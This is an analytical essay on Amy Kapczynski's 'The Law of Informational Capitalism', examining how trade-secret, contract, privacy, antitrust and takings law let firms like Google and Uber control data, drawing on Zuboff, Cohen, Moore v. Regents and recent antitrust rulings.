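# Amy Kapczynski's "The Law of Informational Capitalism"

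## The essay and its case against Zuboff's account of Google

*The Law of Informational Capitalism* is a review essay by Amy Kapczynski, a professor at Yale Law School, published in the March 2020 issue of the *Yale Law Journal*. Kapczynski argues that firms such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Uber get their power from law. In her account, legislatures and courts made the rules that let these firms gather data and profit from it, and newer legal doctrines now protect the results from voters who might want to change them.

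The essay reviews two books from 2019. Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which attacks the business model of the largest internet firms. "Surveillance capitalism" is her name for a business that turns records of human behaviour into predictions, sells them, and then tries to shape the behaviour. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, wrote *Between Truth and Power*. She prefers the sociologist Manuel Castells's wider term "informational capitalism", meaning a capitalism in which productivity comes mainly from processing knowledge and data. Kapczynski admires Zuboff's description of the firms but thinks it too narrow, and she builds her own argument on Cohen's.

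Kapczynski came to the subject from intellectual property. She counts herself among the scholars who campaigned for open access to knowledge, and she concedes that their ideas helped to consolidate the new private power, or at least did not contest it enough. She also co-directs the Law and Political Economy Project at Yale and co-founded its blog. Legal scholars in the law and political economy movement study how law distributes economic power and how to make that power democratic, and they mainly criticise neoliberalism. In an interview with The Syllabus, *Amy Kapczynski on how the law and neoliberalism changed each other*, Kapczynski treats neoliberalism as both an ideology and a way of running the state that favours markets and limits democratic authority over them. She and several colleagues set out the movement's programme in a longer article, which the *Yale Law Journal* published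 in April 2020, a month after the review.

### Robert Hale and the coercion in every bargain

The essay rests on an idea about markets from the legal realists, a school of American lawyers in the early twentieth century. In 1905, in *Lochner v. New York*, the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The decision reflected the doctrine of laissez-faire, which holds that the market is a natural order and that regulation intrudes on it from outside. The realists replied that law is not outside the market, because markets consist of legal rules.

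Robert Hale put the argument most sharply in 1923. A man who needs bread can't just take it from a shopkeeper, because property law lets the shopkeeper refuse and the police will enforce that refusal. So the man needs money, and if he owns nothing, he has to work for someone who does. The law also lets a factory owner refuse him. But the man can threaten to withhold his labour, and since the law forbids forced labour, the owner must pay to get it. The wage they agree on reflects the strength of the two threats. If the law changes, for example to permit or forbid strikes, the wage will change too, even though nobody has ordered anyone to pay a different wage.

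For Hale, then, a minimum-wage law changes the terms of coercion that already existed. Kapczynski concludes that coercion is everywhere in markets and that the nature of markets depends on law.

Hale's argument has a limit, because if every purchase is coercive, calling a purchase coercive doesn't show that it is troubling. Kapczynski, following the legal historian Barbara Fried, accepts that a society still needs a normative theory of which kinds of coercion to allow. But Hale's argument does rule out defending a market outcome on the ground that the state had no part in it.

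In her telling, the economic analysis of law brought back the old division between politics and the economy. It supplied the kind of theory that had been missing, one based on efficiency. Under the usual test, named after the economists Kaldor and Hicks, a decision is efficient if the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose a city can build one park, and a rich district would pay ten million dollars for it and a poor one two million. Under this test, the city should build the park in the rich district and leave any compensation to the tax system. Because willingness to pay depends on having money, a standard that looks neutral tends to follow the existing distribution of wealth. Kapczynski and her LPE colleagues call the body of law built on such reasoning the "Twentieth-Century Synthesis" and regard it as a new form of laissez-faire.

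### From better search results to steering people

Zuboff's account starts with Google as an ordinary firm. People who use a search engine leave traces, such as the words they type and the links they click. Google used these traces to improve later searches, and then for spell-checking, translation and voice recognition. At this stage, the people who supplied the data also benefited from it.

Google's business changed in 2002, when it found that the traces held more information than it needed to improve its services, and that it could use the excess to predict which advertisement a person would click. Zuboff calls this excess "behavioral surplus". The early predictions used the websites a person had visited, the advertisements they had seen and how they had reacted to them. Google then ran auctions in which advertisers could bid according to how likely a click was. More data improved the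 predictions, and better predictions brought more clicks, so Google had a continuing reason to collect everything it could. Zuboff's 2020 book chapter *Caveat Usor* explains that the dot-com crash had shaken investors' confidence in the young company, and its leaders needed advertising revenue quickly. When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, it disclosed that its revenues had grown by 3,590 per cent over the period of the change.

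Search alone could not meet that demand for data, so collection spread to browsers and phones, then to apps that record location, health and friendships, and then to household objects. By 2017 almost half of American homes had a television that tracked what people watched and sent the record back for advertising. Zuboff's examples even include internet-enabled vodka bottles and rectal thermometers. In her account, prediction first needs a large volume of data and then data of many kinds.

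In the last step, the firms go beyond predicting behaviour and start to influence it, since that is the surest way to predict it. Zuboff calls the capacity to know and shape people's behaviour through networked devices, for others' ends, "instrumentarian power". Morgan's review of the book, *Shoshana Zuboff’s The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, distinguishes the three techniques she describes. Tuning means arranging cues that people hardly notice, much as the seats in a classroom face the teacher. Herding means controlling the surroundings so that some actions become impossible, as when a lender remotely disables a car after the borrower misses a payment. Conditioning means rewarding chosen behaviour until it becomes routine.

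Zuboff relies mainly on two cases. The first is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that sent players through real streets to catch virtual creatures. It came out of a unit inside Google that later became a separate company. Businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid to have the game bring players to their doors, which Zuboff compares to advertisers paying for clicks. The second is an experiment that Facebook ran on 61 million people before the 2010 US elections, in which changing the messages in users' feeds raised turnout. Zuboff describes the cues as subliminal, which is a stretch, because the message was a visible reminder to vote, with a button users could press to tell friends they had voted. Users did not know, however, that they were part of an experiment.

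### How well the firms can control behaviour

Kapczynski accepts most of this as a description of what the firms want, but she doubts whether they can do it. The best-known study in favour of psychologically targeted advertising, by Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017), found a very small effect of about one extra purchase for every 7,700 people targeted, or roughly 0.013 per cent. In a state where three million people vote, an effect of the same size would move about 390 of them, and only if a campaign reached every voter. A few hundred votes can matter, since Florida decided the 2000 presidential election by 537, but an effect this small is still very far from remote control.

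Even the small number may be too high. Other researchers pointed out that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned users to the advertisements, so differences in age or sex could account for part of the result, and that only two of the five experiments had positive results. Kapczynski cites the journalists Jesse Frederik and Maurits Martijn, who think companies may well spend fortunes on advertising that doesn't work. An advertiser who targets the people most likely to buy will see many of them buy, including those who would have bought anyway, and the people who manage advertising budgets have little reason to check whether the advertising caused the sales.

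None of this refutes Zuboff's own examples. The turnout experiment involved no advertisement, and *Pokémon Go* worked by offering people a game they wanted to play. Small effects can also be very profitable for a firm that reaches billions of people, but Zuboff's claim is about the loss of human autonomy. Kapczynski says it would be foolish to dismiss the worry, since there were few studies in 2020 and the techniques would improve.

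Zuboff also holds that human awareness threatens the firms' revenues, and that their influence depends on getting round it. She cites research in which the ability to think ahead was the best protection against persuasion. Her account would give the firms a motive for secrecy, but the advertising studies are a better guide to how much behaviour they change through it.

Kapczynski supported her scepticism about advertising with a broader scepticism about AI, which has dated. She cited driverless cars that kept failing to arrive, image classifiers that an overturned school bus could fool, Google's flu-tracking system, which failed badly in 2013, and IBM's Watson, which gave dangerous advice on cancer treatment. These failures were real, but they were a poor guide to what AI would be able to do. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and AI systems have solved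 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This progress does not refute her doubt about advertising, however, because even a very capable system may have little influence when all it can do is choose which banner to show.

Kapczynski also suspects a simpler motive, which is that firms collect data in large part to charge each customer as much as that customer will pay. If Amazon can tell who would pay more for an audiobook, it can raise the price for that person. This requires predicting behaviour but not modifying it, and it would be a serious form of power even if all of Zuboff's fears about the mind were unfounded.

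### Apple, monopoly and unequal exposure

Kapczynski considers the thin evidence in Zuboff's book a lesser problem than its choice of subject. Zuboff says little about Amazon's power over its warehouse workers, or over the merchants who sell on its site while Amazon watches their sales and competes with them. Kapczynski gives figures to show the scale of what is missing. Google handled 89 per cent of American internet searches, according to a newspaper report of January 2018. Google and Facebook took 63 per cent of online advertising spending in 2017. Google and Apple had 99 per cent of the mobile-phone market, which makes sense only as a share of operating systems. These figures are old and do not show current shares.

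Kapczynski cautiously connects market concentration to stagnant wages and to the growing share of income at the top. Information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, and a network becomes more valuable to each user as others join, so a few firms could plausibly come to dominate these markets. Following the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, she denies that the technology makes this inevitable, because law and politics shape both the technology and the markets.

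Kapczynski argues that the omissions in Zuboff's account stem from the alternative Zuboff prefers. Zuboff contrasts surveillance capitalism with "advocacy-oriented" capitalism, in which firms use technology to give individuals what they want, and her model is Apple in the iPod era. She lists complaints against Apple, including offshoring, tax avoidance and conditions in its suppliers' factories, but treats them as missteps. In one of the book's anecdotes, a repossession agent comes for an elderly couple's car, learns that they have been choosing between medicine and car payments, and settles the debt himself. Zuboff tells the story to show what is lost when software handles repossession. Kapczynski is astonished that Zuboff is not more troubled that the couple had to choose between medicine and the car.

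Kapczynski acknowledges that the critic Evgeny Morozov made the point about Apple before her, in a long review for *The Baffler*. In *The Surveillance Business*, published in the *New Left Review*, Lucas traces Zuboff's outlook to her earlier work with James Maxmin. In that work, consumers' desires exist before any business does, and a clever entrepreneur releases them. Josiah Wedgwood was the first such entrepreneur and Henry Ford the second. *Caveat Usor* also discusses Ford, using his five-dollar day to represent a time when firms needed their customers and their workers.

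Critics can fairly fault Zuboff's book on surveillance for leaving out subjects such as warehouses, because she predicts that ownership of the means of behavioural modification will be the "fountainhead" of capitalist wealth and power in this century. To support a claim that broad, she has to address other explanations of wealth and power, and monopoly is an obvious one. She says that Amazon's anticompetitive practices and Apple's employment policies are vital issues, but different from hers. Morgan thinks that critics have let the title distract them from the middle of the book, where Zuboff works out how the machinery of behaviour modification operates, and that the book succeeds on those terms. This would be a good defence if Zuboff had kept to those terms. Specialists complained instead about what the book does cover. Kirstie Ball, a surveillance scholar whom Morgan quotes, found few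 surprises in a book about things her field had been studying for twenty years.

Kapczynski objects, too, to Zuboff's "we". Automated decisions about welfare have cut disabled people off from support, and flawed algorithms have helped to decide who gets bail. Marketers sort people into high-value and high-risk groups and keep their best offers for the first. The data-analysis company Palantir sells its profiling tools to police departments and not to the defendants. A teenager who spends too long on Instagram is also exposed, but the stakes are different. What makes the gap odd is that Zuboff's own book of 1988, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, had shown in detail how computers in a paper mill affected workers and managers differently. (Kapczynski is less careful when she turns to energy. She says that training one language model takes as much as making and running one American car over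 its lifetime; the headline of the article she cites has five cars, and measures carbon.)

Zuboff's 2020 chapter partly answers these objections. She describes contractors for Google who offered homeless people of colour in Atlanta five-dollar gift cards for scans of their faces, and warns that if people could own and sell their data, the poor would end up selling theirs. She keeps her position on monopoly, arguing that breaking up Google or Facebook would address some anticompetitive conduct but leave smaller firms free to carry on the same surveillance. That is a reasonable point about surveillance, but it does not address the problems of merchants on Amazon. Her main distinction is still between the firms and everyone else, whom she groups together as "users".

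### The charge of lawlessness

The objection that matters most to Kapczynski's own project concerns Zuboff's treatment of law. Zuboff compares Google to British capitalists in distant colonies who operated beyond the reach of law, and writes that ["lawlessness has been a critical success factor"](S1) for surveillance capitalism.

The phrase suggests a market that grew up without law. On Hale's account, no such market is possible. If a firm may record what people do without asking them, the law has given the firm a liberty and those people no right to object, and a legislature or a court could change both. Cohen had made a similar complaint in a short review in 2019.

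Zuboff discusses law more than the phrase implies. On pages 108 to 112 of her book, she covers First Amendment doctrine, which firms invoke against regulation, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for most of what their users post. Kapczynski acknowledges those pages in a footnote but thinks they do little to explain how law sustains the firms.

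Two other legal reviewers, a justice of the California Supreme Court and a University of Chicago law professor, read Zuboff differently in *Economies of Surveillance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*. They say she places her hopes in law and the state because she doubts that private resistance, such as signal-blocking phone cases, will be enough. They are right, but this does not answer Kapczynski, because a writer can look to the state for a remedy and still overlook its part in causing the problem. The reviewers worry mainly that Zuboff exaggerates in what the historian Richard Hofstadter called the "paranoid style", that she neglects the benefits of the new tools, and that a state with broad control over surveillance would also endanger liberty. Kapczynski uses Hofstadter's phrase for the opposite fault, the habit among reformers of regulation of fearing only the state and never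 private power.

Zuboff did not drop the idea either. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, an article for *New Labor Forum*, Zuboff (2019) insists that surveillance capitalism is an economic creation and that democracies can therefore constrain or even outlaw it. In her 2020 chapter, she proposes banning the trade in predictions of human behaviour, as societies ban the trade in human organs, and giving people a right to decide whether any part of their lives becomes data. Kapczynski's complaint that the book ended in vague appeals to outrage has less force against the chapter. But Zuboff still writes there that the business has thrived in "the absence of law and regulation", and that democracy has simply not tried to control it, rather than tried and failed.

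Zuboff's own history makes this hard to accept. She reports that after the attacks of September 2001 the US government lost interest in online privacy and became interested in what the firms could collect, that Google built a formidable lobbying operation, and that political campaigns came to value targeted messages. These are reasons why officials chose one set of rules over another. Zuboff has a good case, at least for the United States, if "lawlessness" means only that regulators put few restrictions on the firms. She is wrong if it means that the firms did not need law, but Hale's argument alone cannot show how much that error weakens her account, since it applies equally to any business. To show that, Kapczynski has to name the particular rules that make Google's data more valuable to Google, and she finds most of them in Cohen.

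## How law turns data into private capital: trade secrets, contracts and Moore v. Regents

Cohen takes her framework from Castells, who sorted economies by what makes them more productive. In an agricultural economy this was mainly land and labour, and in an industrial one it was new sources of energy. Today it is the technology for generating knowledge and processing information, which Castells called "informationalism". He counted advertising, healthcare and finance as information processing, and even manufacturers now owe much of their profit to branding and just-in-time production. Kapczynski prefers this framework because it can account for the merchants, drivers and warehouse workers whom Zuboff leaves out.

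### Cohen's three shifts

Cohen describes three changes, all dependent on law, that made such an economy possible. One is the enclosure of intangible things. American law began to let companies own patents and copyrights and control what their employees create. It also relaxed the rules on licensing trademarks, so McDonald's could closely control the work of hundreds of thousands of people without formally employing them.

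Another is "datafication", turning finance, labour and land into records that firms can process and trade. Uber and TaskRabbit break work into separate jobs and track each one. Mortgages became easy to trade in bulk partly because looser recording rules let lenders transfer them quickly through a private electronic registry.

The third change is that buying and selling have moved onto platforms. A platform connects buyers with sellers and helps sellers learn about buyers. The Sears Roebuck catalogue was an early example. Digital platforms can grow much larger, partly because of network effects. More riders make Uber more attractive to drivers, and more drivers shorten the wait for riders, so both groups come to depend on Uber. Platforms get their power from this dependence. A platform can also charge one group nothing and profit from the other, so a regulator who looks only for higher consumer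 prices may miss the harm.

Like Benkler, Cohen doesn't think the technology made any of this inevitable. In *Introduction* (2018), a journal piece on platforms and the law, she describes legal institutions as arenas where interested parties fight over what counts as normal business and what counts as harm.

Patricia Aufderheide (2019), in *Julie E. Cohen, Between Truth and Power*, admired the book's detail on how law and regulation helped the firms, but found its remedies vague. Cohen looks to social movements and human rights, and warns that any countermovement will be compromised. Aufderheide also thought the portrait too bleak, because online advertisements still often miss their target. She warns that the book is demanding, and Kapczynski calls it extremely dense. Kapczynski's essay is useful partly as a summary of it.

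### Control without ownership

Most of what Google and Uber depend on belongs to nobody under intellectual property law. Copyright doesn't cover facts, and it protects a database only if someone selected or arranged the contents in an original way. Patent law excludes algorithms as such. Google patented its PageRank method and Amazon patented one-click shopping, but neither patent covers the records of what people do. Most intellectual property scholars opposed creating property rights in personal data. Cohen says the familiar statement that nobody owns data is formally true but false in practice.

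Kapczynski begins by rejecting the comparison of data with oil. Unlike oil, data does not exist until someone decides what to record and in what form. A taxi ride leaves no trace of its route unless a device logs it, so control over data starts with control over the recording.

Uber, for example, runs every trip through its servers, so it holds the record of all its trips in a city, while a driver or a rider sees only their own. Neither can tell from the app exactly how Uber sets a fare or chooses a driver. Contracts protect this technical advantage. Everyone who uses the app must accept terms that Uber wrote and will not negotiate. Such contracts deny users control over their data and access to the firm's secrets, and platforms make similar demands of their vendors and collaborators. Some firms also forbid users to do research that might reveal how the platform works.

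A platform can control data through contracts when everyone who could see the data has to go through the platform, because anyone who could leak it has then agreed to the platform's terms. Scholars used to discount contracts as a source of power over information because a contract binds only those who agree to it. Trade-secret law covers many of the leaks that contracts don't prevent. If an engineer takes Uber's pricing code to a competitor, Uber can also sue the competitor if the competitor knew or should have known where the code came from. Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, made such a claim against Uber, accusing it of using files that a departing engineer had taken. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

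Together, the technical control, the contracts and the trade secrets amount to what Cohen calls de facto property, exclusive control that works like ownership although no law defines it as ownership. It is weaker than legal ownership because trade-secret law does not stop a rival from finding out the same thing independently. Uber controls its collection of ride records but has no exclusive right to the facts in them, so Lyft can log its own rides on the same streets, often with the same drivers. This limit makes little difference to a driver, who has no collection to compare with Uber's, but it matters a lot for competition, because the value of the control then depends on how much of the market passes through one firm. Network effects may therefore explain a good deal of what Kapczynski attributes to trade secrecy and contract.

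### The widening definition of a trade secret

Kapczynski adds legal history that Cohen's book lacks. Courts had to accept "click-wrap" agreements, in which clicking a button counts as consent, before platforms could bind millions of people. The definition of a trade secret also had to broaden.

The *Restatement of Torts* of 1939, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, defined a trade secret as a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors. The secret had to be for continuous use in running the business. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, a model statute for the states, dropped that requirement. It covers any information that has actual or potential value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, as long as the holder makes reasonable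 efforts to keep it secret. The change extended protection to information about a single event and to negative information, such as costly research proving that a process does not work.

The American Law Institute left trade secrets out of its second *Restatement of Torts* because it no longer regarded them as a branch of tort law. It covered them again in its 1995 *Restatement* on unfair competition, which lists pricing and marketing techniques and the identity and requirements of customers as information that can be a trade secret. In 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act let holders sue under federal law.

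The definition of a trade secret widened, but platforms may not have needed it to. The 1939 text already mentioned compilations of information and gave a list of customers as an example, so a court in 1950 could have treated a large customer database in daily use as a trade secret. The later changes matter more for information that is fleeting, or that has no use yet but might have one, which describes much of what a platform collects. Kapczynski acknowledges that nobody has written the full history, and the few texts she cites show changes in definitions rather than in what firms won in court.

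### Why free taking is also a legal rule

To explain why firms may collect the data in the first place, Kapczynski draws on Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, a Yale law professor who in the 1910s analysed legal relations as pairs. If one person has a right, someone else has a duty, and if one person has a liberty to do something, someone else has no right to stop it. A law that lets the first comer take a thing therefore settles a dispute over it just as a property law would, but in the taker's favour. A rule that lets anyone collect data does the same, which is why Kapczynski rejects Zuboff's word "lawlessness".

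In Hohfeld's scheme, a liberty to take something doesn't include a right to keep others away from it. If the law did no more than let anyone collect data, the data would be as open to Google's rivals as to Google. So firms also need secrecy and contract to keep others away from the data they collect.

Cohen compares the first stage to the public domain, the stock of works and ideas that anyone may use. Aufderheide calls the comparison imperfect because Felix the Cat remains in the public domain however many T-shirts carry his picture, whereas data is open only for a moment before a company processes it and others must contract for it. She is right about the difference, but it helps Cohen's argument more than it hurts it, because Cohen wants to explain how firms turn an open resource into a closed one.

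### John Moore's spleen

Kapczynski's main example of a court choosing such a rule is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a California Supreme Court decision. Law students usually read it in property or health law courses, but she wants them to read it as a founding case of the information economy.

John Moore learned in 1976 that he had hairy-cell leukaemia, and went to the UCLA Medical Center, where David Golde treated him. Golde told him that he had reason to fear for his life and should have his spleen removed, and Moore agreed in writing. Before the operation, Golde and a researcher, Shirley Quan, arranged without telling Moore to take pieces of the spleen for research unrelated to his care. For almost seven years, Moore travelled back from Seattle for visits that Golde said were necessary for his health, and at which Golde took blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm.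 When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, the defendants said no.

By August 1979, Golde had used Moore's white blood cells to establish a cell line, a population of cells that can keep growing in a laboratory. The university obtained a patent on it in 1984. A biotechnology company, Genetics Institute, gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. The drug company Sandoz joined later, and the payments rose by $110,000. Kapczynski says the proteins the cells could produce were potentially worth billions. Moore's complaint cited a figure of about three billion dollars, but trade periodicals had forecast that amount for the whole class of proteins. All these facts come from the complaint, which the court had to take as true because the case had not yet gone to trial.

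Moore sued for conversion, the tort of interfering with someone else's property. If the cells were still his, he could claim a share in everything the defendants made from them. Five of the seven justices rejected the claim. They found no earlier case of a patient keeping ownership of removed cells. They also reasoned that a California statute on the disposal of human tissue left patients very little control over removed tissue, and that the patented cell line was legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body. Moore argued that if Californians could control the use of their faces, they must be able to control their cells. The majority replied that the genetic material in question was the same in everyone.

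The majority then asked whether to extend conversion to cover Moore, which is the part of the case that interests Kapczynski. Conversion is a strict-liability tort, so a scientist who received a sample in good faith would be as liable as Golde. Laboratories exchanged thousands of cell lines, usually for free. The majority thought that extending conversion would turn every sample into a ticket in a "litigation lottery" and that companies would stop investing. It left any such change to the legislature.

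The court ruled partly in Moore's favor. It held that a doctor must disclose any research or financial interest that may affect his medical judgment, and it let Moore sue Golde for failing to do so.

Justice Broussard, dissenting on conversion, argued that the majority was protecting innocent researchers who were not in the case. In his view, a patient has the right to decide, before an organ is removed, how it may be used afterwards, and Golde had denied Moore that right by hiding what he knew. Broussard argued that a court could let innocent researchers keep the value of their own work and limit Moore's damages to the rest. Justice Mosk doubted that the free exchange of cells still existed, because patents, exclusive contracts and trade secrecy were already restricting it. The patent papers for Moore's cell line stated that only the investigators who discovered it had ever had access to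 it.

Justice Arabian, who was in the majority, wrote separately that Moore was asking the court to mix "the sacred with the profane" by recognising a right to sell one's own tissue. Some readers have therefore taken the case as a refusal to allow a market in the human body. Kapczynski, following Cohen, rejects that reading because, as Broussard had already pointed out, the decision allowed everyone except Moore to profit from his cells.

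Kapczynski is less fair when she says that the court dismissed Moore's interest in autonomy. The majority named a patient's right to make his own medical decisions as one of its two most important considerations, and the claims it let him pursue rest on that right. It protected his control over his treatment but denied him a share of the proceeds, and that denial is enough to support her criticism of how the decision distributed the gains.

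### From cells to data

Moore's cells resemble a search history in that someone collects the material while providing a service, the person it comes from knows little about its value, and the law rewards whoever develops it. Cohen calls this the logic of "productive appropriation".

Kapczynski does not show, however, that *Moore* affected the data economy. She names no later decision that relied on it to let a company collect clicks or locations, so the case is better evidence of how judges reasoned about new raw materials than of where the firms' rights came from. A victory for Moore might not have changed much, because conversion law developed around physical objects, and recording a person's movements takes nothing out of his possession. A share of the proceeds would also have been worth little to most users. Moore's cells were valuable enough for a company to pay for exclusive access,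 while one person's search history adds almost nothing to a collection of millions.

Internet users are in one respect even worse off than Kapczynski's comparison with Moore suggests. Moore kept a claim because his doctor owed him a duty of loyalty and had to disclose conflicts of interest, but a search engine generally owes its users no such duty.

Kapczynski pairs *Moore* with *Nader v. General Motors Corp.* (1970), in which New York's highest court dealt directly with personal information. Ralph Nader was about to publish *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the safety of GM's cars. He alleged that GM's agents had questioned his acquaintances, followed him, made threatening calls, sent women to entrap him and tapped his telephone. The court, applying District of Columbia law, held that merely gathering information about a person does not invade his privacy. Kapczynski cites the case for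 this rule, which favors data brokers.

But Nader won the appeal. The court let him sue over the wiretapping, and held that "overzealous" surveillance might be unlawful even in public. For example, it could be unlawful if an agent had come close enough to Nader in a bank to see which notes he was withdrawing. In a concurring opinion, Judge Breitel went further and suggested that exhaustively monitoring and cataloguing acts that are "normally disconnected and anonymous" might itself invade privacy. Data brokers now do something close to this. The case shows that there was a legal basis for a different rule in 1970, which supports Kapczynski's larger point that free collection was a choice.

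### Consent, immunity and health records

Kapczynski lists several other rules more briefly. For example, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, generally allowed companies to collect data if they gave notice and obtained consent by contract. She thinks consent cannot justify the collection because people have no real idea what the sensors around them record or what anyone will do with the data. The commission has since gone further in some cases. In January 2024, it barred the data broker X-Mode from selling sensitive location data, such as records of visits to medical clinics.

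Platforms also benefit from Section 230, which gives them immunity for what users post, and from weak penalties for data breaches. In 2024, a federal appeals court narrowed that immunity in *Anderson v. TikTok*, holding that it did not cover TikTok's own recommendations of videos to a child. Other appeals courts have read the immunity more broadly.

Health records show how an exemption can create a market. HIPAA, the federal privacy statute of 1996, restricts what hospitals and insurers may do with patients' records, but it does not restrict records that give no reasonable basis for identifying the patient. Holders may trade such records without telling the patients or the doctors and nurses who wrote them. Two former Google employees founded Flatiron Health in 2012 to pool cancer patients' records for research, and the drug company Roche bought it for $1.9 billion in 2018.

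### What the courts have changed

Kapczynski warned in 2020 that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, greatly strengthened these contracts by making it a crime to violate some terms of use. The Supreme Court reduced the risk of prosecution a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. It did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

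Contracts still have much of their force without the backing of criminal law. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not violated the anti-hacking statute. Later that year, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

Antitrust law has changed more. Kapczynski, drawing on the legal scholar Lina Khan, argued that since the 1980s courts had focused so narrowly on prices that platform power was hard to see and challenge. Courts have since found, under the existing statute, that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search, which is free to users, and in the technology for placing online advertisements. In November 2025, however, a judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now competed with it. The commission appealed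 in January 2026.

The remedies against Google have been modest. In the advertising case, the judge refused to break up the business and ordered "a litany of behavioral fixes", as Law360 put it in *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*, that aim to stop Google from favouring itself over rival advertising firms. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Sandeep Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but let it keep its competitive weapons. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

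The search case bears more directly on de facto property. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share part of its search index, and some data about how people use its results, with qualified competitors. The order does not cover advertising data, but it opens part of a collection that secrecy and contract had kept closed, on the ground that the data helps sustain a monopoly. The order benefits rival companies but gives the people whose searches produced the data no control over it and no share of its value.

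Both sides have appealed. The government wants to keep the monopoly finding but overturn the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict thrown out. The parties jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are also still arguing in the trial court about what the order requires, where Google says the government is demanding more than the judge intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

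## How takings, speech and trade law shield data-driven firms

The *Moore* majority refused John Moore a share in his cells and told anyone who disagreed to ask the legislature. A legislature can also replace trade secret and contract rules it dislikes. The most original part of Kapczynski's essay concerns rules that put such legislative changes out of reach. Cohen mentions the doctrines involved but discusses none of them at length.

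Kapczynski takes the word "encasement" from the historian Quinn Slobodian, whose book *Globalists* (2018) follows a group of neoliberal thinkers connected with Geneva. They wanted the state to protect markets from voters, partly through international institutions, rather than leave markets alone. Kapczynski uses the word for any legal device that puts market entitlements beyond democratic revision. She finds that firms use property claims, free-speech claims and trade agreements for this purpose.

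### Secrets as property

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell a product. The Supreme Court held that data protected as a trade secret under state law is property under the clause, and that publishing it can be a taking if this upsets the owner's reasonable "investment-backed expectations".

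Monsanto won only in part, as Judge Lucy Koh explained in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide statute let companies mark data as secret and barred the agency from disclosing it, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted before 1972, when the statute did not address disclosure, or after 1978, when it openly allowed the agency to publish health and safety data. On this reading, a government may have to pay if it breaks a promise of secrecy, but not if it announced in advance that it might publish the data.

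Kapczynski argues that lower courts have gone further, citing *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to tell regulators what was in their cigarettes, and let the regulators publish the ingredients if that could benefit public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down, although the state had made no promise like the one in the pesticide statute. The court treated public health as one factor to weigh against the companies' expectations. It gave that factor little weight because the state had no evidence that the secret ingredients were harmful, though outside researchers could hardly have produced such evidence without knowing the ingredients.

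The same reasoning could cover much software, since a ranking formula fits the definition of a trade secret as well as a cigarette recipe does. Companies had already made the takings argument against disclosing fracking chemicals, the workings of voting machines and the prices of medicines. Kapczynski expected Google, Facebook and Palantir to make it against any law that forced them to publish their algorithms or open their data to competitors. The Takings Clause would allow such a law if the government compensated the companies. But no state is likely to pay for the secrets of Google's search engine, so in practice the compensation requirement would work as a ban.

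Kapczynski was right that companies would bring takings claims, but courts have mostly rejected them. Even the court that decided *Reilly* rejected a similar claim in 2005 from pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against CDK Global, which sells software to car dealers and stores their data. CDK had challenged an Arizona law that required such companies to let dealers share that data with other software firms. The case is close to the one Kapczynski had in mind, and the takings argument did not stop the law from taking effect.

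*Stolfi*, from the same court, concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their costs, profits and reasons for the increase when the price of a drug that costs at least $100 a month rises by 10 per cent or more in a year. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, argued that every disclosure under this public-interest exception would be a taking, and a trial judge agreed.

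Koh reversed him. She reasoned that companies reporting under the Oregon law know about the exception, as Monsanto knew the rules after 1978, and can sell elsewhere if they value their secrets more than the Oregon market. PhRMA called that choice illusory. Koh admitted that the objection had some support, because in 2015 the Supreme Court had refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit farmers received in exchange for part of their crop, but she thought drugs were closer to pesticides than to raisins. PhRMA's case was also weaker because it had challenged every possible use of the exception without waiting for Oregon to disclose a particular secret.

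An AI developer or a search engine company could still argue that its case is different. Koh relied heavily on the long history of drug regulation, and software companies have much less of one, so they can more plausibly claim they never expected to disclose anything. But once a disclosure law was in force, they would have the same advance notice for anything they built afterward as Monsanto had after 1978.

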